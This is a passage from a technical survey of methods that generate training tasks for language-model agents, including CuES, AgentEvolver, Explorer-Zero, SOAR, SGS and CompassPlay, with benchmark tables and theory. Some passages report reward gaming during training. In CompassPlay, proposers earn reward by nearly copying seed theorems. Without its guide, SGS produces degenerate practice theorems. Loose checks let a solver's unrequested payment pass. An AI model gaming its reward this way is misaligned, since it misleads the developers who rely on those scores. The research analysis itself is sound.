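AgentEvolver also explores before it writes, but it needs more from the developer, who supplies an environment profile listing the entities in the environment, their attributes and the operations that apply to them. In Zhai and colleagues' example, the environment is a game map. The entity's attributes are roads, buildings and traffic lights, and the operations are moving, waiting to cross and entering a building. A language model is given this profile and explores at a high temperature, which makes unusual choices more likely. It first takes a few steps to get an overview, then follows up what looks promising. In the second phase it is shown only its most recent observations, which is meant to keep it from settling into one pattern of behaviour.

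Another model call takes a condensed record of the exploration and the user preferences, and writes a task request that fits both. The preferences set the difficulty by specifying how many elements a solution involves. In the experiments, Zhai and colleagues asked for hard tasks with two entities, three attributes and three operations.

Another call extracts a reference solution from the same record. Because the solution comes from the exploration and not from the agent in training, even a task well beyond the agent's current ability can have one. The system drops tasks that share too many words with earlier ones, and compares meanings to steer new tasks away from old ones. Finally, it runs each reference solution in the environment and removes the tasks whose solutions fail.

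The reference solution then goes to the judge, a large Qwen3 model. Zhai and colleagues tested how much this matters by training agents on the same synthetic tasks with three versions of the judge, varying only the scoring. With a plain judge, the agent barely improved. Adding the rules for zero and graded scores helped considerably, and adding the reference solution brought the agent close to one trained on human-made tasks. Good goals were therefore not enough without a good judge. The view is easier to defend if "well-designed" covers both the task and its reference solution.

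Another experiment shows that rewarding individual steps as well as the outcome can do harm. AgentEvolver can use a language model to label every step of a run as good or bad, and a weight $\alpha$ sets how much these labels count relative to the outcome. With $\alpha = 0.30$, a 14B agent reached 45% on AppWorld after 20 training steps, against 28% for an agent trained on outcomes alone. By the end of training it had fallen to 43%, while the outcome-only agent had risen to 55%. Agents trained with weights of 0.10 and 0.20 finished at about 59%. Zhai and colleagues suspect that the heavily weighted agent overfitted to the labels. The tasks were the same throughout, so the decline was due to the reward term.

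### Gains on the benchmarks' own tasks

Mai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on CuES tasks and tested it on AppWorld, WebShop (a simulated online shop) and multi-turn tasks from BFCL v3 (a benchmark for calling software functions). Scores are average success rates, in per cent, over eight attempts per task.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 11.76 | 45.54 | 33.78 |
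| WebShop | 25.74 | 63.55 | 37.81 |
| BFCL v3 | 25.69 | 43.00 | 17.31 |

These gains are large, and a lenient training judge cannot have inflated them, because the benchmarks score the final test by their own criteria. The agent also improved on BFCL, whose test tasks take several turns of conversation, even though the generated tasks did not strictly follow that form.

The experiment supports CuES as a recipe, but it doesn't show that executability, diversity and relevance are what made the recipe work. Every other model in the comparison is off the shelf, from small Qwen models to GPT-4o. The untrained Qwen2.5-14B is a fair control for the network's size and starting ability, so the training had some effect. But the comparison includes no copy of that model trained on the original tasks, on another generator's tasks, or on tasks made without much care. An agent that practises nearly any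 task in AppWorld will get used to the login procedure and the format of the calls, and gains on Qwen models may have causes other than the training goals.

The starting scores also depend heavily on the set-up. Zhai and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen2.5-14B at 18.0 on AppWorld and 41.6 on BFCL v3, while Mai and colleagues measured it at 11.76 and 25.69. The CuES-trained agent's 43.00 on BFCL is therefore only 1.4 points above the score Zhai and colleagues got from the same model without training. Prompts, settings or the selection of BFCL tasks may explain why the starting scores differ, but the difference means that scores can be compared only within each paper.

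Unlike CuES, the AgentEvolver experiments by Zhai and colleagues compare agents trained on the benchmarks' original training tasks, on synthetic tasks, and on a mixture of the two. The scores are again averages over eight attempts.

| Model and benchmark | Untrained | Original tasks | Synthetic tasks | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, AppWorld | 18.0 | 46.1 | 44.3 | 48.4 |
| 14B, BFCL v3 | 41.6 | 68.6 | 60.3 | 73.0 |
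| 7B, AppWorld | 1.8 | 16.1 | 23.2 | 21.8 |
| 7B, BFCL v3 | 29.8 | 58.8 | 49.0 | 65.3 |

Training on synthetic tasks alone did better than training on the original tasks only for the 7B model on AppWorld, possibly because this model had the lowest starting success rate, 1.8%. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and uses the differences between their scores to train the agent. If the chance of success were 1.8% on every task, eight attempts would all fail about 86% of the time, and with a pass-or-fail reward the agent would learn nothing from them. The synthetic tasks came with a judge that gives graded scores, so even when every attempt failed, some could score higher than others. If the original tasks kept their pass-or-fail tests, the small model had much less to learn from them.

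The 14B model succeeds often enough to avoid this problem, and on AppWorld it did slightly better after training on the original tasks than on the synthetic ones (46.1 against 44.3). When scored on the best of eight attempts instead of the average, it did better with the synthetic tasks (65.5 against 61.5). The synthetic tasks may have taught the agent to do more kinds of things, but less reliably.

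On BFCL, training on the synthetic tasks scored lower than training on the original tasks, by 8.3 points for the larger model and 9.8 for the smaller. After every turn, the benchmark checks both the state of the system and the path of function calls against a stored answer, and the original tasks give practice in exactly that format. If the synthetic tasks were written for a single request, like those of CuES, they were less relevant than the originals, and neither diversity nor executability makes up for that. This explanation is a guess, because the comparison probably changed both the goals and the scoring, and a weaker judge on BFCL would produce the same pattern of results.

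In all four rows the mixture beat the original tasks. The coverage bound gives a reason to expect this. Zhai and colleagues write the mixture as

$$p_{\text{hybrid}}(g) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{target}}(g) + \lambda\, p_{\text{task}}(g),$$

where $p_{\text{task}}$ is the distribution of synthetic tasks and $\lambda$ is their share. A target goal's weight in the mixture is at least $1-\lambda$ times its weight in the target, so $C_{\text{cov}}$ can be no larger than $1/(1-\lambda)$. With equal shares it is at most 2, however odd the synthetic tasks are. (This step is not in the paper, and it assumes draws from the target distribution itself. A finite set of original tasks leaves gaps, which synthetic tasks may fill.) The researchers also halved the influence of the synthetic tasks on each update, to reduce bias. They credit the gain to added variety, though mixing in synthetic tasks may have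 raised the sheer number of tasks as well. Either way, a developer needs real target tasks before there is anything to mix.

In a separate test, adding more synthetic tasks had a limited effect. The agent reached 40.3% with only 100 tasks, and it kept improving with 200 and then 500, but by less each time. Zhai and colleagues take the strong result with 100 tasks as a sign that the tasks are diverse. The generator could also be running out of new kinds of task early, since drawing more samples from $p_{\text{train}}$ can't add kinds of task that the distribution doesn't contain.

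Their cross-domain results fit less well with the emphasis on relevance. Training the 14B model on synthetic AppWorld tasks raised its BFCL score from 41.6 to 56.0, while training on synthetic BFCL tasks raised it to 60.3. Tasks made for a different environment therefore produced roughly three quarters of the gain (14.4 of 18.7 points). The reverse effect was small. Training on BFCL tasks raised the 14B model's AppWorld score from 18.0 to 22.9, compared with 44.3 for AppWorld tasks, and the 7B model's score fell from 1.8 to 1.2. Some of what these agents learn seems to be general skill at using tools, which they can learn from most tasks, but AppWorld appears to require more skills specific to it.

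### Replacing the judge with a check

Both Tongyi Lab systems leave the verdict to a language model. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) instead has the model write a program that gives the verdict. As the challenger, the model tries out the tools and then writes a task in four parts: an instruction, a verification function, an example solution and three failure cases. In an online shop's customer service, the instruction might be to exchange a steel water bottle for a glass one. The verification function looks up the order in the database, the example solution makes the right exchange, and a failure case exchanges the bottle for the wrong item. The system runs all the code and keeps the task only if the function accepts the solution and rejects every failure case.

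With Llama-3.1-8B as the challenger, 47.7% of tasks passed when the function only had to run, 9.5% when it also had to accept the example solution, and 5.2% when it also had to reject the failure cases. In agents' runs that one of the researchers labeled by hand, requiring a working solution removed many impossible tasks. It also raised the share of functions that accept almost anything, because such functions accept the example solution too. Requiring functions to reject the failure cases removed those false passes. Many unfair failures remained, mostly because an instruction left something out, such as which of several recent orders to return.

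Strict filtering can also reduce diversity. Filtering made the example solutions more uniform in length when the 8B model wrote the tasks, but only slightly when a 70B model wrote them.

Llama-3.1-8B's average over four tool-use environments rose from 12.0% to 23.5% after it was trained on its own tasks. A rival method, Proposer-Agent-Evaluator, reached 12.9%. It writes tasks from the documentation and the first screen without exploring, and uses the same model to judge the runs. Zhou and colleagues also trained a version of the small model to imitate a larger one on the generated tasks, whether or not the larger one had succeeded. That version doesn't use verdicts, and the advantage over the rival method shrank from 10.6 points to 2.1. This suggests that much of the advantage came from better scoring, although the larger model may also cope better with vague tasks.

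One of their tests shows that higher success in training does not always bring higher success on the test tasks. In an environment for calculations, they varied the number of training tasks and the number of attempts at each. More attempts always raised success on the training tasks. Success on the test tasks fell slightly with 200 training tasks, hardly moved with 400, and rose steadily only with 800. The verification functions were of the same kind throughout, so diversity made the difference. But training on 800 self-made tasks still gave worse results than training on 800 tasks that the researchers had modelled on hand-written examples resembling the test. This suggests that relevance mattered too, or the extra care they took over quality.

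*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) scores the solver without a written test. A proposer explores the environment, announces a task and carries it out. The system saves the state in which the proposer finishes, and the solver succeeds if its run ends with matching changes. The proposer can also mark subtasks along the way, and the system saves the state at each one. A solver that fails the whole task receives a score equal to the fraction of subtasks it completed, so a group of failed attempts can still differ in score.

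This proposer learns, unlike the explorers in CuES and AgentEvolver. Its reward is $1 - |2\hat p - 1|$, where $\hat p$ is the solver's success rate on a task, so the reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. The proposer gets another 0.3 for each distinct subtask and for each type of action it used. It gets no reward for a proposal that fails a set of simple rules, one of which requires every app or object in the instruction to appear in the proposer's own run.

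The table gives success rates in per cent. ALFWorld is a text-based household and ScienceWorld a text-based science laboratory. The agents had 4 billion parameters on these two and 30 billion on AppWorld.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.14 | 7.03 | 25.15 |
| Self-Challenging tasks | 66.40 | 35.69 | 51.93 |
| Explorer-Zero tasks | 85.07 | 42.92 | 59.67 |
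| Human-made tasks | 95.71 | 49.63 | 62.65 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-made tasks | 98.57 | 63.26 | 69.20 |

On AppWorld the agent came within three points of one trained on human-made tasks. Training on self-made tasks and then human-made ones gave the best results everywhere, though the first stage also adds 200 training steps. Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler proposer that wrote tasks from the description of the environment without acting in it. On ScienceWorld the resulting agent scored 4.80, below the untrained model. Letting the proposer act raised the score to 24.70, and adding subtasks raised it to 42.92. This is the best evidence so far for executability, but the simpler proposer also had a cruder check, which took the most common end state among the solver's attempts as the right answer.

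Matching states can also misjudge a solver's work. On AppWorld, the check covers only apps that the task mentions and that changed in the proposer's run, so a solver that also sends a payment nobody requested could pass. Only one state is saved per task, even when a request has several good answers. One of the printed tasks leaves little room for a second correct result because it names a new playlist and all four songs to put on it. Users are often less exact, and a generator that needs exact outcomes will have trouble representing their requests.

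Nothing in the proposer's reward measures relevance. Its AppWorld tasks also became narrower in some respects during training, with the share that involved several apps falling from 27% to 18% despite the bonus for using more apps. The solver may have done so well anyway because, in a small environment, almost any demanding task resembles the ones the benchmark's designers wrote. A suite with hundreds of functions, of which users need twenty, would be a harder case.

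### Measuring the three properties

Mai and colleagues give each property a number. For executability they use the pass rate, the share of generated tasks that pass quality control. For diversity they use self-redundancy: they turn each task's text into a vector, find its $k$ nearest neighbours among the generated tasks, and average the similarity, so a lower value means more variety. For relevance they use a relative energy distance between the original tasks $X$ and the generated tasks $Y$:

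$$\text{ED}_{\text{rel}} = \frac{2\,\bar d(X,Y) - \bar d(X,X) - \bar d(Y,Y)}{\text{mean distance between two different original tasks}},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average distance between a member of the first set and a member of the second. If the two sets coincide, the value is zero. On a line, with original tasks at 0 and 1 and generated tasks at 1 and 2, the average distance between the sets is 1 and the average within each is 0.5, which gives a value of 1.

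They then switched the concept pool on and off and recorded what happened to the tasks.

| Benchmark and setting | Pass rate | Self-redundancy | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, no pool | 0.616 | 0.648 | 0.044 |
| AppWorld, with pool | 0.664 | 0.648 | 0.051 |
| WebShop, no pool | 0.167 | 0.678 | 0.121 |
| WebShop, with pool | 0.211 | 0.557 | 0.343 |

On WebShop, the pool made tasks more executable and more varied, and it nearly tripled their distance from the original tasks. Mai and colleagues call this shift deliberate, since the original tasks are concentrated in a narrow region. The extra variety may help if the originals are a poor sample of what users want, but if users want what the originals contain, the pool has moved practice away from their needs. The three measurements can't distinguish these cases, and there is no rule for how much distance to accept for a given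 gain in variety.

The pass rate is also a doubtful measure of the training goals. The agent trains only on tasks that passed quality control, whether five in six candidates failed or one in six. A low rate mainly means that the generator has to produce more candidates for each task that passes. It affects the training distribution only if some kinds of task fail more often than others.

The energy distance measures less than relevance as Mai and colleagues define it. It compares vectors built from the words in each task, weighted by rarity, so two requests with similar wording can lie close together even if one takes three calls and the other thirty. Smaller distances also didn't go with larger gains. The agent gained least on BFCL, whose synthetic tasks were closest to the originals, and most on WebShop, whose tasks were furthest away. Three benchmarks with different starting points cannot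 settle whether the distance predicts gains. A better test would train one agent on the WebShop tasks made with the pool and another on those made without it, but they compare such settings only by the three numbers.

The first two numbers can be computed from the generated tasks and the environment alone. The third requires $X$, which Mai and colleagues describe as "original/target" intents and which a developer with only the apps would lack. This is harmless for studying a benchmark, but they also use the distance to recommend settings for each benchmark. For WebShop, they recommend smaller batches and shorter runs because these bring the tasks closer to the originals.

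## Second view: the choice of training goals needs a sample of the target

Mai and colleagues use original tasks to measure the relevance of synthetic tasks after they are written. Other researchers use such information during training, to steer which tasks the proposer writes. They argue that a reference set has to guide the choice of tasks, because a task can be valid, different from earlier ones and suitably hard, and still teach the agent nothing its users want.

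### Rewarding the proposer for difficulty

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, proposed the rule that this view attacks. One language model acts as both proposer and solver. As the proposer, it writes small Python programs with inputs. As the solver, it has to work out a missing piece, which can be the output, the input or the program. Running the code shows whether the answer is right, so scoring errors are a minor concern. The solver attempts each task several times, and its success rate $s$ determines the proposer's reward:

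$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1,\\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With eight attempts, a task that the solver gets right once earns 0.875, and a task that it gets right seven times earns 0.125.

The zeros are well justified, because *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) proves that most existing training methods learn nothing from questions that a model always fails or always gets right. The rule has also worked well in practice. Two 7B models that trained only on their own coding tasks gained 10.9 and 15.2 points on mathematics.

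Zhao and colleagues say the reward "captures the expected improvement" of the model after training on a task, but they do not specify what the model should improve at. Suppose a solver succeeds in two of eight attempts at each of two tasks, splitting a restaurant bill in a payment app and building a playlist of 1970s songs. The proposer's reward is 0.75 for both. Suppose also that practice on the bill raises success on money requests by 2 points and leaves music unchanged, while practice on the playlist raises success on music by 2 points and lowers success on money requests by 1.

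If 70% of requests concern money, the bill raises the target objective by 0.014 and the playlist lowers it by 0.001. If 70% concern music, the bill raises it by 0.006 and the playlist by 0.011, so the playlist is the better task. The tasks, the solver and the success rates are the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only these will rank the two tasks the same way for both groups of users and be wrong for one of them.

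Checks on validity and variety don't help to choose between the bill and the playlist, because both would pass. Zhao and colleagues use such checks when they discard programs that fail to run and prompt the proposer for tasks unlike its earlier ones.

### Moving goals towards a known target

Researchers in robotics had already used the target to choose training goals. *Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation* (Ren, Dong et al., 2019) studied simulated tasks such as pushing a box to a given point. It built on hindsight experience replay, a technique for learning from failed runs. If the box ends up in the wrong place, the agent treats that place as if it had been the goal and learns from the run as a success. But these substitute goals lie wherever the agent already pushes the box, which may be far from the target.

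Ren and colleagues choose among the substitutes with the help of a bound. They assume that a policy's value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between two goals. In the notation used so far, with true rewards in both objectives and the same starting states, their theorem becomes

$$J_{\text{target}}(\theta) \;\ge\; J_{\text{train}}(\theta) - L\, D(p_{\text{train}}, p_{\text{target}}),$$

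where $D$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance one has to move goals to turn one distribution into the other. To see why it holds, pair training goals with target goals in the cheapest way. The values in each pair differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the goals, and averaging over the pairs gives the bound. Unlike the total variation bound, this one gives credit for training goals that lie near the target.

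Suppose the success rate changes by at most 0.1 per centimetre. In earlier runs the agent pushed the box to two spots, one 5 cm to the left of the target and one 6 cm short of it. It can now reach the first spot 40% of the time and the second 70% of the time. The first gives a lower bound of 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 on the success rate at the target, which is uninformative because it is negative. The second gives 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so it is the better practice goal even though it is further away.

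In each round, the algorithm draws a batch of goals from the target distribution and matches each one to a different stored run. The matching favours runs with a point that is near the target goal and that the agent can already reach reliably. The agent then practises reaching those points, and as it improves, the practice goals move towards the target. *Complex Robotic Manipulation via Graph-Based Hindsight Goal Generation*, a follow-up from 2020, describes the method as suited to targets that differ a lot from the starting states.

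Ren and colleagues could sample target goals at any time and measure the distance between two points on a table. When the goals are requests in English, newer methods need another way to tell whether a task leads towards the target. Researchers have tried measuring the gain from training on the task, asking a language model, and comparing gradients.

### SOAR: train a copy and measure the gain

*Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) takes the most direct approach. Its system, SOAR, is for mathematics problems so hard that a model fails all of 128 attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning has almost no rewards to learn from. SOAR starts with two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a teacher that proposes problems and a student that solves them. It uses half of the hard problems to guide the teacher and keeps the other half for the final test.

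The teacher writes several sets of 64 question-answer pairs. For each set, a copy of the student trains on the pairs for ten steps and then attempts 64 of the real hard problems. The teacher has no access to these problems and receives only a reward for the set, which is the copy's accuracy minus the student's accuracy before training, averaged over repeated trainings to reduce noise. The student then returns to its earlier state. When the average gain over three rounds exceeds one percentage point, the student trained on the best set becomes the new starting point.

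This reward estimates the change in the target objective, because the hard problems are a sample of the target and have correct answers. It therefore responds to scoring errors as well as to the choice of goals. If a set's wrong answers mislead the student and it doesn't improve, the teacher earns no reward. Some wrong answers are harmless. Sundaram and colleagues found that 63% of the questions behind the student's promotions were well posed but only 33% had correct answers. Teachers trained on a difficulty reward, which was highest when the student succeeded half the time, gave correct answers more often (55%), but their students did worse. Those teachers had also lost about 70% of the base model's diversity.

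Adding SOAR's questions to training helped a student solve more held-out hard problems from the MATH dataset than training on the hard problems alone. The share solved at least once in 32 attempts rose by 9.3 percentage points. On HARP, another set of competition problems, the gain was 4.2 points. Using more computation on the hard problems alone did not produce the same improvement.

### SGS: ask a guide

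*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen et al., 2026) relies on a language model to judge each task. The target is a list of 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The system, SGS, uses copies of one 7B model as proposer, solver and guide. For each theorem still without a proof, the proposer reads the statement and writes a simpler, related theorem. The solver makes eight attempts at each theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.

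The guide compares the new theorem with the target theorem. It rates relevance from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy as 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises and 0 otherwise. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the score zero. In all other cases

$$R_{\text{guide}} = \max\big(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})\big).$$

The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by $1 - s$, but it is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. For example, a theorem with relevance 4, complexity 1 and no redundancy scores 6. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the reward is 4.5 before Bailey and colleagues rescale rewards within the batch.

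The guide's instructions give a renamed copy of the target theorem a relevance of 0, but under the formula a tidy copy would still score 3 out of 8. SGS has a stronger safeguard, because it starts only from theorems that the solver has failed to prove. A copy of such a theorem is usually just as hard, so its success rate and reward are both zero.

SGS would eventually prove an estimated 67.1% of the targets, about 7% more than training on the targets alone. Removing the guide lowered the estimate to 65.5%, and the practice theorems became long chains of alternatives joined by "or". The solver then had far more provable theorems to practise on, but it proved fewer of the targets.

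When Bailey and colleagues also stopped showing the target theorems to the proposer, the advantage over ordinary training disappeared. The proposer still produced many theorems of useful difficulty, but they didn't help with the targets. This strongly supports the second view, since both versions used the difficulty reward without a guide. It also suggests that most of the benefit comes from showing the proposer the targets. The guide contributed 1.6 points, only slightly more than the 1.1-point uncertainty that Bailey and colleagues give for such estimates.

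### CompassPlay: compare gradients

A small training step helps the target when the gradients of the training and target objectives have a positive inner product, as derived earlier. *CompassPlay* (2026) uses a version of this condition to reward the proposer. The solver first attempts the proposed task. If it succeeds sometimes but not always, the method takes a verified solution and computes the gradient of the solver's loss on it, which shows how the parameters would have to change to make that solution more likely. It does the same for the worked solutions in a reference set and averages the results. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

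$$r_{\cos}(x) = \frac{\langle g(x),\, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\; \lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}.$$

The score is 1 when training on the task would move the solver in the same direction as training on the reference set, 0 when the two directions are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite. The method scores each task separately, without first training the solver on it. It recomputes the reference gradient as the solver learns, because a task that helps early in training may not help later.

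The cosine is a substitute for the distance that Ren and colleagues measured on a table. Two requests are close if learning one would change the solver in much the same way as learning the other, even if they share no words.

Unlike the gradient condition, the cosine ignores the length of the gradients. With a reference gradient of (1, 0), a task with gradient (3, 4) has an inner product of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, while one with gradient (1, 0) has an inner product of 1 and a cosine of 1. The inner product ranks the first task higher even though much of that task's effect is in an irrelevant direction. *CompassPlay* compares the two rewards in one run each. Over the last quarter of training, the cosine reward scored 2.3 points higher on coding and 3.0 points higher on mathematics, although the inner product had been ahead on mathematics for much of the run.

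The method departs from the theory in a second way. The solver learns from the rewards for its own attempts, but the gradients measure how well it would imitate fixed solutions. Using gradients of the expected reward on both sides would be closer to the theory. In a single run, that version was less accurate with the same computing budget, and a full run took 161 GPU-hours instead of 93.

### Results on coding and mathematics

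The main experiment uses Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and the coding tasks of Absolute Zero. The two main versions differ only in the proposer's reward, which is either the difficulty rule or the cosine. The reference set is 32 problems from the MATH training set, with worked solutions. The proposer is never given this set, and the solver trains only on coding tasks. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over the last quarter of training, with standard deviations where there are three runs.

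| Training | Runs | Coding (3 benchmarks) | Mathematics (5 benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.63 | 40.54 |
| Solver only | 1 | 55.01 | 48.03 |
| Difficulty rule | 3 | 56.91 ± 0.72 | 47.72 ± 1.07 |
| CompassPlay | 3 | 58.41 ± 0.18 | 50.37 ± 2.87 |

CompassPlay beat the difficulty rule by 1.50 points on coding and 2.65 on mathematics, and its average was higher on each of the eight benchmarks. The coding gain is smaller but more reliable. If we treat the runs as independent, the coding gain is about 3.5 times its standard error, and the mathematics gain is only about 1.5 times its standard error. The mathematics scores varied widely between CompassPlay's three runs, so much of the mathematics gain could be due to chance.

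The clearer gain came on coding, which is also odd because the reference problems were all mathematics. These problems may have favoured tasks that exercise general reasoning, or the cosine may help for a reason unrelated to their content. A run with an unrelated reference set would help distinguish these explanations, but the ablations vary only how the method computes and compares the gradients.

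"Solver only" means that the proposer gets no reward of its own, although its tasks still change because it shares weights with the solver. On mathematics, this version scored 48.03, against 47.72 for the difficulty rule. The difference comes from a single run and is well within the noise, so it doesn't show that the difficulty rule did harm, but there is no sign that it helped either. If it didn't help, the large gains in mathematics that Zhao and colleagues reported may come mostly from practice on coding tasks in general rather than from the reward for difficulty. On coding, the difficulty rule scored 1.9 points higher.

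The single solver-only run beat CompassPlay on MATH500, the benchmark closest to the reference problems. It scored 66.11, compared with 63.34 for CompassPlay and 60.73 for the difficulty rule. CompassPlay's lead over solver-only training came from other benchmarks, including AMC23, which has only 40 problems. More solver-only runs would show whether these differences are due to chance.

### Copying the reference theorem

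In a second experiment, *CompassPlay* applies the method to the 3,323 Lean theorems of Bailey and colleagues. The proposer receives a theorem that the solver has already proved, called the seed, and writes a new theorem based on it. This experiment has no outside set of worked proofs, so the method uses the gradient of the seed's own proof as the reference.

This lets the proposer easily earn a high reward by copying the seed, because a copy has almost the same proof and so almost the same gradient. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies, meaning that their Jaccard index $J$ with the seed was above 0.8. This index is the number of distinct tokens (words and symbols) that two statements share, divided by the number that appear in either. Under the difficulty rule, the share of near-copies dropped below 1% by iteration 40. An audit at about that point found that 77.5%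 of CompassPlay's eligible theorems were identical to their seeds apart from names and spacing.

SGS also shows theorems to its proposer, but only ones that the solver has not yet proved, so copying one usually earns no reward. The CompassPlay experiment started from proved theorems instead, which removed this safeguard. In the coding experiment, the proposer never saw the reference problems, so it could not copy them.

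The remedy is to multiply the cosine by a novelty factor:

$$r(x) = r_{\cos}(x)\,\big(1 - J(x, x_{\text{seed}})\big).$$

If a near-copy has a cosine of 0.95 and shares 18 of 20 tokens with the seed, $J$ is 0.9 and the reward falls to 0.095. A related theorem with a cosine of 0.4 and a $J$ of 0.4 gets 0.24, so writing something new now gets a higher reward than nearly copying the seed.

The share of near-copies then stayed below 0.5% from iterations 60 to 150. A comparison with the difficulty rule, based on the average number of additional targets proved between iterations 15 and 115, shows that novelty alone was not enough. Each version was run once.

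| Proposer's reward | Near-copies at iteration 115 | Additional targets proved |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine only | 71.2% | +3.1 |
| Novelty only | 0% | −7.9 |
| Cosine × novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

With both factors, the solver took 93 iterations to prove as many theorems as it did in 150 with the difficulty rule, and used 40% fewer GPU-hours. Its final lead was small, at 2,031 theorems to 2,010. The version that mostly copied still did slightly better than the one using the difficulty rule, so in this test the copying wasted practice without making the solver worse.

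The novelty factor prevents only copying that is visible in the wording. A restatement of the same theorem in different symbols would have a low $J$ and could still earn a high reward. The factor also does not make the seed more representative of the target. The solver can already prove the seed theorem, so a task that resembles it may not help with the theorems that remain unproved.

### Cost and target information

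| Method | Information about the target | Extra work to score tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty rule | None | None beyond the solver's attempts |
| SOAR | Hard problems with correct answers | Training and testing copies of the solver |
| SGS | All target statements and a proof checker | A guide's rating of each task |
| CompassPlay, coding | 32 problems with worked solutions | Gradients for tasks and reference problems |
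| CompassPlay, Lean | Target statements and the solver's own proofs | Gradients for tasks and their seeds |

SOAR has the most direct measure and needs the most compute. *CompassPlay* reimplements it because no public code was available. Each round required 16 training runs and yielded only two to four different reward values for 256 tasks, because all the tasks in a set share one reward. Twenty rounds took 109 GPU-hours, whereas a complete CompassPlay run of 200 steps took 95. The reimplemented SOAR scored 42.15 on coding and 33.16 on mathematics, below the untrained model. But this was a single run that changed five parts of the original recipe, so it is better evidence of how much compute SOAR needs than of how well it can work. Sundaram and colleagues also name compute as the method's main limitation.

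CompassPlay's gradients still add to the compute needed for training. A training step took 222 seconds, compared with 163 for the difficulty rule, and a full run took 95 GPU-hours, compared with 71. After about 40 GPU-hours each, the difficulty rule led by 1.8 points on coding and 0.5 on mathematics. At 69 GPU-hours, CompassPlay led by 1.0 points on coding and 0.7 on mathematics. For a developer with a fixed compute budget, CompassPlay's advantage is therefore smaller than in the main results.

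The methods also need different things from a developer. SOAR needs only a way to tell whether an answer is right. CompassPlay's coding version needs a complete solution to imitate, which for the app-suite agent would mean a recorded run that correctly fulfils a user's request. SGS needs the full list of targets and a checker that is always right, but no solutions. A person's knowledge of what is useful also entered SGS's training through the guide's instructions, which Bailey and colleagues refined by reading generated theorems over a long test run and noting their flaws.

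### Is the target still unknown?

One objection to the second view is that it avoids part of the problem it set out to solve, because a developer who has a reference set of 32 target goals can already observe part of the target. Such a developer could also add those goals directly to the training set, and Zhai and colleagues got better results from mixing original tasks with synthetic ones than from the original tasks alone.

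The usual reply is that 32 problems take little effort to collect. A developer who could never write thousands of training tasks may well manage a few dozen examples, and the proposer can supply the rest. SOAR's results support a stronger version of this reply. Training directly on its hard problems soon stopped helping because the student almost never solved one, but training on generated questions chosen for their effect on those same problems led to further progress. A small sample can therefore be more useful for choosing tasks than as training material. This is untested for CompassPlay, because no version in its coding experiment trained on the 32 reference problems.

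The reply works for SOAR and for CompassPlay's coding experiment, but not for the Lean experiments. In those, the solver practised on the same theorems used for its final score, and every statement was known from the start. The Lean experiments show that knowing the target helps in choosing practice tasks, but not how little of the target one needs to know.

Thirty-two examples is also a small sample for a varied target. If a kind of request makes up 5% of what users want, a random sample of 32 has about a 19% chance of containing no example of it. For a kind that makes up 2%, the chance is 52%. The reference gradient may still favour tasks that help with a missing kind, if the skills overlap, but the sample can't confirm that. *CompassPlay* doesn't test the size of the reference set separately from other changes, so nobody knows whether 32 is more than enough or too few. The sample also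 has to come from the right domain, so someone had to decide that mathematics was the goal before choosing 32 mathematics problems.

Information about the target does not have to be a sample, however. *SearchMaster* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that answer questions by searching through documents. The difficulty rule has the same weakness there, because a question that takes one lookup and a question that takes a long search can have the same success rate. *SearchMaster* therefore bases the proposer's reward on the smallest number of different search queries used in any successful attempt. When the solver succeeds on only some attempts, the reward is 0.28 if that number is one and 0.84 if it is at least eight, before any penalty for opening too many documents.

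This requires no reference problems, only the judgement that the final tasks will need long searches. With a 9B model, average accuracy on six search benchmarks rose from 38.19% to 51.52%. This gain is for the whole system over the untrained model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the search-depth reward. But it suggests that a developer who can describe what the target tasks require may be able to steer the proposer without any examples of them. For the app-suite agent, a developer with good reason to expect requests that involve several apps could reward such tasks.

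## Third view: train for the worst target that could come

The third view is that training should prepare the agent for every target that could plausibly come, rather than for a single guess. A developer can do this without examples or a good description of what users will ask. The developer defines a range of possible goals and environments, searches it for cases where the agent falls furthest short of what is achievable, and trains on those. If the shortfall becomes small everywhere in the range, the agent will do nearly as well as possible on any target in it.

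### Regret and expected return

A minimax-regret policy makes the largest regret (the shortfall from the best policy) in the set of possible goals as small as it can be:

$$\pi_{\text{MMR}} \in \arg\min_{\pi}\ \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\ \big[V^*(g) - V_\pi(g)\big].$$

Most research on this idea keeps one goal and varies the environment, such as the layout of a maze. Each variant is called a level. The definition applies to levels in the same way as to goals, and a level can include a user's request.

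In an invented example, two imperfect policies compete in two environments.

| Environment | Share of training | Best possible success | Policy A | Policy B | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

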